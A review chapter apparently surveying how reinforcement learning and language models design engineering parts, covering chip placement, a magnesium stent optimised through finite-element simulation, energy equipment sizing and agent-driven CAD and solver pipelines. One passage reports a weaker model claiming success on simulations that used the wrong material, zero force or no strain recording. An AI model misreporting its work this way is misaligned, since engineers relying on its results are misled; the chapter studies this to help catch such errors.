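$$I \le \Phi A\Omega\,\Delta\lambda$$

where $\Phi$ is the source's brilliance, $A$ the detector's area, $\Omega$ the range of directions it accepts and $\Delta\lambda$ the range of wavelengths. NeutronGym rejects any design more than 10 per cent above this limit. Such a bound is valuable because it can expose simulator exploitation without a second simulator. It cannot expose the beamstop leak, in which real neutrons reach the detector by the wrong route. The check is also active only in the two families that maximise intensity, so it played no part in the 77 per cent result or the other gains reported here.

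### BesiegeField

The neutron tasks fix the layout and leave two or three numbers to choose. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the structure as well. The environment, BesiegeField, uses the physics of the building game *Besiege*. The model writes a program that attaches wheels, hinges, logs and powered blocks one by one, and the game simulates the finished machine.

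Invalid machines receive zero reward. A vehicle's reward is the distance it travels. A throwing machine's reward is the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its distance, but only if the boulder rises above three metres. The height condition closes a specification loophole that would let a machine earn reward by rolling or carrying the boulder.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 9,982 valid machines designed by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then trained it with GRPO for 400 updates. The table gives the average and best scores from 50 machines per model.

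| Training | Throwing, average | Throwing, best | Vehicle, average | Vehicle, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 2.41 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Examples only | 0.11 | 5.54 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.13 | 5.92 | 3.72 | 24.08 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 7.14 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

The averages barely differ given their uncertainty, and training did not make valid machines clearly more common, but the best vehicle went more than twice as far. In a design campaign, the best machine is the one that matters if the engineer can simulate all 50, but a maximum from 50 attempts can depend on a single lucky machine. The model trained on throwing also produced a vehicle that scored 43.70, close to the best from the model trained on vehicles. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned skill is not specific to one task, but the same result could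 occur if exceptional machines occasionally turned up by chance.

One version of GRPO takes most of its learning signal from the best machine in each group, because only the best design matters. With groups of 64, this version found the highest-scoring throwing machines during training, in two runs with different seeds.

Reinforcement learning also made the machines more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between two throwing machines as the number of parts that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. In the run that started from the untrained model, the average difference fell from 10.9 parts after 40 updates to 2.4 after 400. For machines built by human players, it was 15.7. The KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, did not prevent this decline. Training mostly improved the details of a mechanism the model already used and seldom found a new one.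 An engineer who wants different concepts should therefore save designs from early in training or train several policies from different starting points. The game's physics is much simpler than real engineering, with no material properties, tolerances or manufacturing limits.

### The dispute over chip placement

The best-known design policy arranges blocks on a computer chip. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers at Google trained a policy to place macros, large blocks such as memories, one at a time. A conventional algorithm then roughly places the much smaller standard cells. The reward is zero until the last macro is placed, when it becomes the negative of a proxy cost. The researchers reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google says it has used the method for several generations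 of its own AI chips.

The proxy cost combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. The real objective is the chip's power consumption, speed and area after the software has routed every wire. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) explains that designers rely on such proxies because the full design process takes too long to run inside a search. Like a surrogate, the proxy replaces a slow evaluation, but experts chose its terms instead of fitting it to finished chips.

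In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), outside researchers rebuilt the proxy-cost code, which Google had not published in full, and compared the policy with other placement methods on public test circuits. They ran the layouts through commercial software to measure final quality, and released their scripts and results. The researchers reported that older methods such as simulated annealing often did as well or better, and that the proxy cost correlated only weakly with final quality.

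Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the critics had not pre-trained the policy on other chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips is the main reason to train a policy. But Google's training circuits are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily repeat its results under the conditions it considers fair.

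The two sides disagree less about the proxy cost than it seems. Google accepted in its reply that the proxy cost correlates only weakly with the final measures, but stressed that the correlation was positive for all of them except cell area, which Google treats as a fixed limit. It also objected that the critics had calculated the correlation only for layouts with a low proxy cost. Leaving out the poor layouts probably does lower the correlation, but a trained policy chooses among good layouts, and a proxy that only separates good layouts from terrible ones gives it little guidance in that choice.

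With a weak proxy, a lower proxy cost is poor evidence of a better chip. Google's chips may still be good, because engineers can take several layouts through the full process and keep the best. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still calls the link between placement factors and final quality an open problem, and favours learning the reward from expert layouts. Before training, a team can test either a proxy or a learned reward by routing a dozen high-scoring layouts and checking whether the reward ranks them in the same order as the routed results.

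## Having a language model write and revise designs

A language model can also design a part without being trained on the task, by reading simulation results and writing the next design. Because the method needs no task-specific training, it can suit a single part for which only a dozen or so simulations can be run. The model relies on the results it has just read and on what it learned from text during pretraining, and it is often hard to tell which of the two produced a good design.

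### The loop

An opening message describes the problem in words: the part and its loads, the values the language model may change, the objective, the limits, the number of simulations, and the results for the starting design. The model replies with one or more new designs. Separate software builds and meshes each design, runs the solver, calculates the score, and returns the results to the model.

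Language models pass many more design tasks when they can revise their answers using feedback. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, control systems, robotics and circuits. A simulation or test script checks each design. Without feedback, the best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 per cent of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 also received its earlier answers with their scores and logs, and its pass rate reached almost 60 per cent after ten rounds. Some of that gain probably came from having ten attempts, because o3's results varied between trials. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 61 per cent in all three trials. On analogue circuits, the models still failed after ten rounds.

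Guo and colleagues also classified the errors of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and broken constraints made up 55 to 67 per cent of the errors, and arithmetic at most 9 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their pass rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The frontier models tested on NeutronGym, for instance, passed almost every task.

### How the model reads results and specifies geometry

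How well a language model can write and revise designs depends heavily on the form in which it receives results and the form in which it can describe a shape. In their magnesium-stent study, Starostina and colleagues treat these two factors as deciding whether a language model can design through finite-element simulation at all.

A stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. This one has five rings of zigzag struts joined by eight links. A balloon expands it inside the vessel, and the struts open at their bends, called crowns. Magnesium stents dissolve in the body over time. But magnesium alloys are less ductile than the metals used in permanent stents, so whether the stent is damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

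The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received the results as text. Tables listed the strain in each of the 60 crowns, named by ring and angle around the tube, along with the score and the margin on every limit. The design files used the same names, so the model could match a high strain in the crown at 150° on ring 2, for example, to the entry that could change it. The model could also write Python programs to analyse the full results for every element.

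To specify geometry, the model wrote a short file of numbers. Shared settings, such as the strut width and the length of the straight legs, applied to the whole stent. Each crown and link could have its own values, and each crown could have up to six smooth bumps on its edges. At an angle $\varphi$ from the crown's tip, a bump moves the edge by

$$a\,(1-t^2)^3, \qquad t = \frac{\varphi-\varphi_c}{\Delta}, \qquad |t|<1$$

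where $a$ is its height, $\varphi_c$ its centre and $\Delta$ its half-width. A bump has four settings, including which edge it is on, so six bumps and three other values make 27 per crown and 1,620 for all the crowns. The links and shared settings bring the total to about 1,650.

This number overstates how many independent choices the model made. In most designs it gave every crown one of two or three shapes, which takes only 27 to 40 values to specify. Choosing such a grouping is still useful, and a person normally does it before starting a classical optimiser.

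This kind of file allows less variation than programs like those that generated the solar-panel structures, because it fixes the numbers of rings, crowns and links. In return, the model could build and check any design without using up a simulation. Someone has to write the parametrisation for each new part, which Starostina and colleagues describe as the most laborious step in the set-up.

### The stent result

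The objective was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, where a crown's strain is the average over its five most strained elements. The single highest strain would have depended too much on the mesh and on the points that hold the stent in place. The redesigned stent had to be as wide inside as the original, and it could not shorten more during expansion or use more metal than the original.

Starostina and colleagues ran pilot sessions while developing the loop, then ran the finished loop once from the beginning. This run used 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design, and reduced the objective by 32 per cent, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. It took 35 hours and cost US$19 in calls to the language model.

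Three quarters of the gain came in the first round, when the model tried three ideas. Making the legs much longer lowered the strain by 15 per cent but left the stent too narrow. Reducing the taper of the crown tips raised the strain. Adding bumps to every crown and changing the links lowered the strain by 24 per cent, but this design exceeded the main limit on shortening and was valid only under a looser one. In later rounds, the model lengthened the legs and brought the shortening well within the limit.

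Every design gets a new mesh, which changes the score slightly even if the shape is practically the same. To measure this effect, Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, and from the changes in score they estimated a standard deviation of 0.0015 for one build. The difference between two builds then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \times 0.0015$. They call twice that value, about 0.004 or 2.5 per cent of the original score, the rebuild noise. The 32 per cent gain is more than ten times as large.

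All four designs scored worse when rebuilt, as expected from the selection effect, since each had been chosen as the best of its run. The clean run's best design scored only slightly worse, at 0.1088.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the original stent comes from an openly published research design, and its crown tips are almost a fifth narrower than its struts, so the bending concentrates there. A good commercial stent would probably have less room for improvement. Second, the clean run depended partly on the pilot sessions. Its opening message contained nothing from them, but the bumps existed only because the model had asked for such a control during the pilots, and the best idea of the first round relied on the bumps.

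### Rules fixed before the run

With so few simulations, a small change in the rules can decide which method wins. Starostina and colleagues fixed these rules before the first call to the model:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the objective, limits and tolerances in advance, and report any later reading separately | Relaxing a limit after seeing which designs break it |
| Charge failed builds, meshes and solves to the budget, and never count them as valid | Gaining from designs that crash the software |
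| Set each limit as an absolute value | Meeting a percentage by changing the quantity it refers to |
| Ignore differences smaller than the rebuild noise | Winning through a lucky mesh |

The rule against percentages prevents a design from meeting the limit on shortening just by making the stent longer. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43 per cent. If the limit were 3.43 per cent, a stent lengthened to 41 mm could shorten by 1.40 mm and pass, even though it loses more length than the original. The absolute limit of 1.36 mm rejects it. GPT-6 Astra proposed a longer stent in two of three single-reply tests in which it was told that the part was a stent.

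Another weakness was that the limit on shortening had a tolerance of 0.03 mm, while the rebuild noise in the shortening was 0.17 mm. The noise arose because the measurement depends on a few mesh points at the ends of the stent. One design passed at first but failed when it was rebuilt. Starostina and colleagues therefore used a looser limit of 1.53 mm to compare methods. The clean run's best design shortens by 1.20 mm and meets both limits. An engineer setting up a similar campaign should still measure the rebuild noise in each limited quantity before choosing its tolerance.

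### A check on the full deployment

The two-hour simulation covers only the expansion. It omits damage to the metal and crimping, in which a device squeezes the stent onto the balloon and bends the crowns the opposite way. Dirk Steglich, who works at the same research centre, had developed a model of the full deployment with Jacques Besson. He used it to simulate the original stent and one design from the pilot sessions, with a different magnesium alloy.

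In the expansion-only model, this design was 25 per cent better than the original, close to the pilot sessions' best of 26 per cent. In the full model, which the language model had never used, its 90th-percentile strain was 14 per cent lower than the original's, so the improvement was only a little over half as large. The change of alloy and the added crimping could both have reduced the improvement.

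| Full deployment model | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Stent diameter at which the worst spot begins to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Porosity at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Crimping force, relative to the original | 100% | about 116% |

The redesign spreads the strain over more metal, so the worst spot has 63 per cent less damage but more of the stent exceeds the threshold. The objective counted only the most strained crowns, so it did not penalise this increase. Neighbouring crown tips also touched when the redesigned stent was fully crimped, which the expansion-only model could not have shown.

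Both stents begin to fail long before they reach their full diameter of about 23 mm. With this alloy, which accumulates damage faster than the others in Steglich and Besson's study, the redesign delays failure but does not prevent it. The clean run's best design was not tested in the full model, so the 32 per cent figure comes only from the simpler simulation.

### Comparison with an industrial optimiser

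Few classical optimisers are practical for a problem this large. Estimating one slope for each of 1,650 values would take 1,651 simulations, or about four and a half months at two hours each. Starostina and colleagues therefore compared the language model with Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser that moves the mesh's surface points in small steps based on the stresses in each solution, allowing each method 15 simulations.

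| Best valid design | Objective | Most strained element | Median crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, clean run | −32% | −32% | −31% |
| Tosca, from the original stent | −10% | +5% | −11% |
| Tosca, from a design by the language model | −20% | −17% | −20% |

Starting from the original stent, Tosca reached its best valid score at the third simulation and then got worse. Its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, kept falling and ended 39 per cent lower. But strain built up next to the links and supports, which Tosca had to leave unchanged. The material model also holds stress constant beyond a certain strain, so where strain was highest, further increases no longer raised the stress.

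Tosca minimised a stress instead of the study's score and ran without the limits on width and shortening, so the comparison is partly between two objectives. Two set-ups closer to the real objective did no better than the original stent in the simulations they ran. Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might get better results from Tosca, and they do not claim that it cannot optimise this stent.

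Tosca did much better when it started from a design the language model had written in a single reply. That design had struts of uniform width and was 7.5 per cent better than the original. Tosca improved it by a further 14 per cent, or 12 per cent on fresh meshes. It thinned the legs and moved the metal to the crowns, a change that the language model's design files did not allow. This suggests letting a language model change the proportions and then giving the result to a shape optimiser, although the combination's final design was still much worse than the clean run's.

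The study did not test a Bayesian optimiser on two or three shared crown shapes, though it could have, since these need a few dozen values at most. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain required the language model's later decisions and how much came from grouping the crowns.

### Fewer variables and larger budgets

The language models' lead shrinks on smaller problems. Starostina and colleagues tested two, a flat plate with a hole (an example supplied with Tosca) and a single crown described by four widths and positions. The table gives the reduction in stress or strain.

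| Problem | Design values | New designs allowed | Language models | Bayesian optimisation | Tosca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 14 | 32% | Not run | 10% |
| Plate | Up to 26 | 14 | 27–47% | 27%, using two values | 36% |
| Single crown | 4 | 12 | 10–22% | 9–15% | Not run |

On the plate, nine of twelve runs with four different language models beat Tosca. Some of Tosca's apparent improvement was also false. It had shaped a sharp step into the edge of the hole that its coarse mesh could not resolve, so the mesh understated the peak stress by 13 per cent. The coarse mesh also understated the peak stress in the language models' designs, but only by 4 to 10 per cent, partly because their bumps are smooth by construction.

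On the single crown, results varied from run to run. Starostina and colleagues had decided in advance to count a language model as better if it beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro did so. The range in the table covers only the nine sessions that used all their simulations. Ten others ended early, mostly because they reached a spending cap, and gained at most 6 per cent. However, the language models' best design still gained 19 per cent when every limit had to be met exactly, compared with 5 per cent for the best classical run.

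*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) includes more repeated runs. The task is to choose and size energy equipment, including solar panels, a battery and a heat pump, for an office building in southern Italy at the lowest cost over 25 years. Each design involves seven on/off choices and 18 sizes or efficiencies, and requires a full-year simulation. The language model changes one to three related values at a time, and the software restores the previous design unless the new one is cheaper.

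One study compared three of Anthropic's Claude models with random search, a form of Bayesian optimisation called TPE, and an evolution strategy that chooses changes at random but accepts them by the same rule as the language model. Each method had ten runs.

| Method | Simulations per run | Runs within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 300 | 0 of 10 | – |
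| TPE | 300 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Evolution strategy | 300 | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

The language models needed far fewer simulations, and because the evolution strategy uses the same acceptance rule, the advantage must come mainly from better choices of what to change. But many of those choices were easy, because seven of the 18 values are efficiencies that cost nothing to raise and three are inverter sizes that also cost nothing. An engineer would set these to suitably high values, and a language model can do the same after reading the cost breakdown, whereas the classical methods had to discover this by trial and error. A fairer test would give the classical methods only the values that involve a trade-off.

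With more simulations, the evolution strategy's best design costs only 0.23 per cent more than the language models' best, a difference Buonanno and colleagues consider small compared with the uncertainty in the model. One simulation takes about seven seconds, so 300 take about 35 minutes. A language-model run took 11 to 17 minutes in most cases but cost between US$0.63 and US$2.26. The time saved would matter much more if each simulation took hours.

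Two earlier studies, as Starostina and colleagues summarise them, fit this pattern. When Wang used a language model to calibrate engineering simulators, its early lead had disappeared by about the fifteenth evaluation. Ferreira and colleagues found that classical optimisers were better than a language model alone at tuning the settings of machine-learning models. In both studies, combining a language model with a classical optimiser worked best.

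Repeated runs matter because a language model can get stuck on a wrong explanation. In two of Sonnet's ten runs, a 750 kW heat pump fell slightly short of the building's cooling demand, and the model concluded that the building needed an 800 kW pump. The 750 kW pump fell short because it had to cool the building and heat water in the same hours. Once other equipment was heating some of the water, 700 kW was enough, but the model never tried a smaller pump again. In both runs it declared the search finished with a design that cost almost 4 per cent more than the best one. The stent has had only one clean run, so nobody knows how often the same procedure would get stuck on that problem.

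### Wrong set-ups reported as successes

In the comparisons so far, people wrote and checked the simulation, and the language model only changed the design. Starostina and colleagues also had the model write the whole study, including the solver input, the objective and the limits, from a description in plain words. They chose a bar of varying width that stretches under load because the best answer is known to be a uniform bar.

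Five of the six language models produced a correct study in most of their sessions, and nine of the ten correct studies found the uniform bar. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5, produced a correct study in only one of nine sessions. In five, its starting design never ran, though three of these sessions took place before the researchers fixed how error messages reached the model. In the other three, the model reported success, but the simulation did not measure what was intended. One simulation used an elastic material instead of a plastic one, one had a pulling force of zero, and one recorded no strain.

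These three simulations returned plausible-looking numbers, so their errors were harder to notice than a failure to run. The same model had improved the single crown in both sessions in which it kept to the set-up it was given, so a model that can improve a design may still write a faulty simulation. An engineer can catch such errors by first running the set-up on a case with a known answer and checking basic quantities such as the total force.

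### Reading results or recalling designs

Stents are well documented, and researchers had published shape-optimised magnesium designs by 2010. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data may have included this work, so the model could have reached a good design largely by recalling it, with little help from the simulations.

Starostina and colleagues tested this by changing what the model received. Given the original stent's results, the model proposed in a single reply to make the struts uniform and remove the narrow tips. Without the table of crown strains, it proposed the same kind of change, but only about half as large. When they kept all the numbers but replaced every physical description with a neutral name, the model moved a link away from a point where the simulation holds the stent in place. This avoided a strain caused by the support but gave no improvement, and the stent shortened by 66 per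 cent more. The basic idea therefore came from the model's prior knowledge, and the results helped it decide how large a change to make.

For the later rounds, they replayed the clean run and swapped the results between crowns of the same kind, so that the highest strains appeared in the wrong places. From each of two starting points, they continued the run twice with real results and twice with swapped ones.

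After the first round, the model had to predict which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. With shuffled results, 14 of its 18 predictions were among the five most strained crowns in the false data, and only one was among the five most strained in reality. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the real five. Just before the best design, the model aimed its changes at the most strained crowns when the results were real, but not when they were shuffled. However, it did not move its main reinforcement to the new places indicated by the false data, and two continuations per version are too few for firm conclusions.

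The test shows that the model used the results for individual crowns, but the corrections it based on them contributed little to the final design. The last two rounds changed the score by less than the rebuild noise. Three quarters of the gain came from the first round, when the model had only the original stent's results and its prior knowledge. Reading the results probably mattered more in the middle rounds, when the model had to balance longer legs against the limit on width.

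Recalling a general rule, such as strengthening a part where it bends most, is ordinary engineering and makes the design no worse. But it limits what can be concluded from the result about unfamiliar parts, for which the model may have no suitable rule. Recall can also mislead the model. Guo and colleagues attributed 10 to 19 per cent of the errors they classified to models applying a memorised solution without adapting it. Buonanno and colleagues state that their experiments cannot distinguish the use of learned design rules from reasoning about the results. Removing their file of prices and equipment data made little difference, but the simulator's output contained most of the same information.

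Before starting a campaign, an engineer can repeat the simplest of these tests by asking the model for one design with the results, one without them and one with neutral names. In the stent study, the original single reply and its three variants cost less than US$3 in total. If the design made without the results scores as well as the one made with them, the model is relying mainly on prior knowledge, and the simulations may be better used by a classical optimiser that starts from that design.

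## Having an agent run surrogates, optimisers and solvers

In the stent study, the language model chose every new design itself. A language model can instead leave the search to an optimiser. It then turns the request into variables, an objective and limits, picks and runs the programs, and interprets the results. An optimiser can compare thousands of designs in the time a language model takes to write a few replies. But a mistake in the set-up affects every design in the search, and the optimiser can exploit that mistake just as it exploits a surrogate's errors.

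### One request, step by step

*A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Zhejiang University that carries out most of the steps from a written request to a finished part. One test request is for a machine-tool column that weighs less than 1.70 tonnes and deforms by less than 25 micrometres under a load of 3 kN.

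Four agents share the work. A designer agent consults handbooks and past cases and proposes concepts. A modeller agent writes a program for CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, then renders the part and uses the images to correct the program. A verifier agent runs a finite-element analysis in Ansys. An optimiser agent writes a script that changes the dimensions, rebuilds the part and calls the verifier again. For the column, experts judged three of the five proposed concepts valid. The first analysis gave a deformation of 30.79 micrometres, 23 per cent over the limit.

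The agents were weakest at geometry. Only 40 per cent of the code for the column's internal ribs was usable with little or no editing. The agents also struggled to find the faces that should carry a load or be held fixed. The table gives the share of each simulation step that they automated.

| Simulation step | Turbine blade | Column | Heat sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing the part | 100% | 100% | 100% |
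| Material and physics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selecting faces and edges | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Applying loads and supports | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Mesh and solver settings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported overall figure | 70% | 82% | 78% |

The overall figure gives every step about the same weight, although a load on the wrong face makes the whole simulation wrong. People had to make the difficult selections by hand. Guo and colleagues' result tables show whether the optimisation script ran but not how much the designs improved, so they are evidence only of less set-up work.

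This system runs a finite-element analysis for every design. If each analysis took hours, an engineer would put a surrogate between the CAD program and the solver. The column's request would then pass through six hand-overs:

| Hand-over | What can go wrong | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Request to specification | The objective measures deformation at the wrong point | An engineer reads the written objective and limits |
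| Specification to CAD | The column looks right, but a rib stops short of the wall | Rebuild the part at both ends of each dimension's range and count the separate solids |
| CAD to surrogate | Dimensions arrive in the wrong order or unit | Send a few training designs through the whole chain and compare the predictions |
| Surrogate to optimiser | The search ends on a design whose stiffness the surrogate overestimates | Limit the search to the region where the surrogate is accurate |
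| Optimiser to solver | Adding a rib renumbers the faces, and the load moves to another one | Compare the loaded area and the total reaction force with the expected values |
| Solver to report | A prediction appears in the report as a simulated result | Store the source of every number with the number |

*RocketAgent* (2026), an agent for the preliminary design of rocket thrust chambers, keeps a record that links requirements, parameters, files, evidence and decisions. When a requirement changes, the agent can use this record to trace which earlier work depends on it.

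### Errors that do not stop the program

A hand-over error is more dangerous when the software still finishes than when it crashes. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on both kinds of error at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components. The agent had to repeat the strength analysis of a turbine rear structure with new loads from the engine manufacturer. The geometry, mesh and method stayed the same, so the agent was not searching for a better design.

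The agent used Claude Opus 4.6. It read the company's written procedure, inspected the files and wrote scripts, but left the engineering calculations to the company's own verified tools. The new loads differed from the previous ones in four ways. A new file format and new names for the connection points would have stopped an ordinary script. Such a script would still have run despite the other two differences, which were imperial units and a factor of 1.04 that the manufacturer had asked for on all forces in one direction. Reading pounds-force as newtons would make the loads 4.4 times too small, and the part would look safer than it was. Leaving out the factor would make one force component about 4 per cent too small, which is hard to notice in a stress plot.

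The agent handled all four changes correctly in ten out of ten runs. In all ten runs where its instructions said to stop if the inputs did not match the procedure, it stopped before running the loads tool.

Ten successes are weaker evidence than they sound. If an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs, the lower limit on its true success rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

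If an agent succeeds in all of ten runs, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 74 per cent. Showing a success rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and showing at least 99 per cent takes 299. Pradas Gómez and colleagues give these figures, by analogy with the rules for certifying aerospace materials, but recommend a minimum of only ten runs before deployment.

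The researchers also fixed problems with the setup before the ten runs. In earlier versions, some tools were invisible to the model, and two company documents contradicted each other about a setting for the computing cluster. Other errors disappeared only when the researchers moved to larger Claude models. The result therefore applies to one scenario with a tuned configuration. That scenario was also a straight sequence of steps, whereas *EngiAI*, a benchmark for multi-agent design systems, includes conditional branches, where an agent has to choose the next step based on an earlier result.

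A second language model graded the results and agreed with the human expert every time, but all ten runs were correct, so this doesn't show whether it would catch an error. The researchers felt more tempted to accept a result once a reviewing agent had approved it, and noticed that they read its conclusion before checking the steps. They suggest planting errors to keep engineers alert, as airports do with baggage screeners, but have not tested this.

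### Writing a model for a solver to optimise

A language model's assumptions are easier to check if it writes them down as equations. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, had GPT-5.5 do this for a small quadcopter and a line-following wheeled robot. The task was to choose one part of each type, such as a motor, battery or wheel, from catalogues that allow about 77 billion combinations for the quadcopter and 22 trillion for the wheeled robot.

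The language model receives the requirements and a list of the properties in the catalogues, and writes the objectives and constraints as formulas. To guarantee a minimum speed, for example, it can require

$$v_{\text{target}} \le \pi\,d\,n$$

where $d$ is the wheel's diameter and $n$ the motor's speed in revolutions per second. An engineer reviews the formulas, corrects them and adds measured values such as friction. A constraint-programming solver then finds the combinations that satisfy every formula and offer the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload. The finished quadcopter model has 34 constraints and the wheeled robot's has 61.

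For comparison, GPT-5.5 also chose parts directly from the same catalogues, producing five designs for each of three objectives on each robot. Wilhelm and colleagues could not verify any of these 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and for the other seven, the catalogues lacked data needed for a full check. On the quadcopter, the missing figure was often the power a motor can sustain continuously.

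The setup of the comparison favours the solver. It checks designs against the framework's own finished model, and the language model that chose parts directly had neither that model's formulas nor a search program. Each direct run produced a single design, whereas the solver could search the whole catalogue. Some of the 23 rejected designs might work as robots and fail only because the framework's model makes a cautious assumption.

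One constant can be enough to reject a design. The quadcopter model calculates flight time as

$$t = \frac{\alpha\,C\,V}{P_h+P_a}$$

where $C$ is the battery's capacity, $V$ its voltage, $P_h$ the power needed to hover and $P_a$ a fixed allowance of 5 watts. The share of the battery's energy that the robot can use, $\alpha$, is set to 0.8, and the flight has to last at least 600 seconds. A quadcopter that would fly for 700 seconds on the full battery flies for 560 under this assumption, so the solver excludes it. With an $\alpha$ of 0.9 it would fly for 630 seconds and stay in.

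The solver guarantees that no combination in the catalogues beats its designs according to the written formulas, but the formulas may not describe the robot correctly. Wilhelm and colleagues tested how much this matters with a second model of the wheeled robot, which an expert had written independently. Only seven of the 34 designs that were optimal under the language model's version satisfied all of the expert's constraints, and 29 of the expert's 69 optimal designs satisfied all of the language model's constraints. The two models disagreed most about battery life, because the expert's model counted all the energy listed for the battery. Neither model is known to be right, so the designs that pass both are the safest to build first.

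Corrections to the model changed the answer just as much. An early version of the wheeled robot's model gave 43 optimal designs. Later versions added drag at the rear contact point, more cautious constants and observations from physical robots. Under the final version, 19 of the 43 designs broke a constraint, and none of the other 24 was still optimal. The proof that the 43 designs were optimal was valid only for the early model.

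### Choosing and configuring the optimiser

Even with a correct model, engineers have to choose an optimiser, and many use NSGA-II out of habit. *Agentic Optimization* (Mashak and Schrum, 2026) tests whether a language model can choose better. The language model reads a description of the problem and picks one of four evolutionary algorithms, a population size, a way of handling constraints and a share of the evaluation budget. After seeing the result, it can use the rest of the budget for another run. A deterministic program evaluates every candidate without a surrogate, and the language model never proposes a design.

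Mashak and Schrum compared five language models with the four algorithms run alone at default settings. Each language model and algorithm had 50,000 evaluations for a power-grid problem and 5,000 for each of the other problems. They scored runs by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of designs covers. The table gives the probability that a run by the language model beats a run of whichever algorithm did best on that problem, so 0.5 means no difference. Plus and minus signs mark statistically significant differences for and against the language model.

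| Problem (variables) | Qwen 3.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car side impact (7) | 0.94 + | 0.13 − | 0.08 − | 0.03 − | 0.08 − |
| Mechanical actuator (20) | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 + | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rocket injector (4) | 0.14 − | 0.88 + | 0.99 + | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Power grid (106) | 0.96 + | 0.24 | 0.16 − | 0.16 − | 0.04 − |

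In these 20 comparisons, the language models were significantly better five times and significantly worse eight times. This is a hard test because an engineer would not know in advance which algorithm would perform best. On average over the four problems, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek did at least as well as each of the algorithms. Gemini and Claude did worse than the strongest algorithm, SMS-EMOA, but better than the other three, including NSGA-II.

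Much of the gain seems to come from the settings. Qwen did best on the car and the power grid by running SMS-EMOA, one of the algorithms it beat, with different settings. Mashak and Schrum think the likely reason is population size. Qwen usually chose 50 designs per generation instead of the default 100, so its search ran for twice as many generations on the same budget. If they are right, an engineer could get a similar gain by halving the population, without a language model. The study did not include tuned versions of the four algorithms, so it doesn't show whether tuning alone would match Qwen's results.

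The language models behaved very differently given the same instructions. GPT never switched algorithms within a run, although it chose NSGA-II in some runs and another algorithm in others. Qwen used the same algorithm in all ten runs on three of the four problems. The other three models often divided the budget between algorithms, which made their results less predictable. Gemini produced the best single run on the power grid, but its median run was worse than that of SMS-EMOA. NSGA-II was never the best algorithm, but Claude used it in every run on all four problems, perhaps because it is so common in the engineering literature. Each language model had only ten runs per problem, so the order of the five could easily change with other problems.

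In a fifth task, designing molecules, the starting designs mattered more than the algorithm or the language model. Every run that started with known active molecules beat every run that did not. An engineer with good earlier designs should therefore include them in the first generation before spending time choosing an algorithm.

These algorithms need thousands of evaluations, so if simulations are slow, an engineer could run the algorithms only on a surrogate. A better-configured optimiser would then also be better at finding designs that the surrogate wrongly rates as good.

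### When the agent can change the problem

*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) gave an agent more freedom than just choosing an algorithm. A designer asked for tree-like branching in a cantilever beam and a phone stand. A topology optimiser has no setting for "tree-like", so the agent looked at images of each result, changed the solver's settings and tried again, four times per trial. A second language model scored the branching from 1 to 5 after each attempt.

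In six of ten trials on each task, at least one structure satisfied the designer. Without the images and the record of earlier attempts, only one of ten phone-stand trials succeeded with the same number of revisions. This feedback probably helped, although ten trials is a small sample. The topology optimiser produced every structure, and the agent found settings that made the structures branch.

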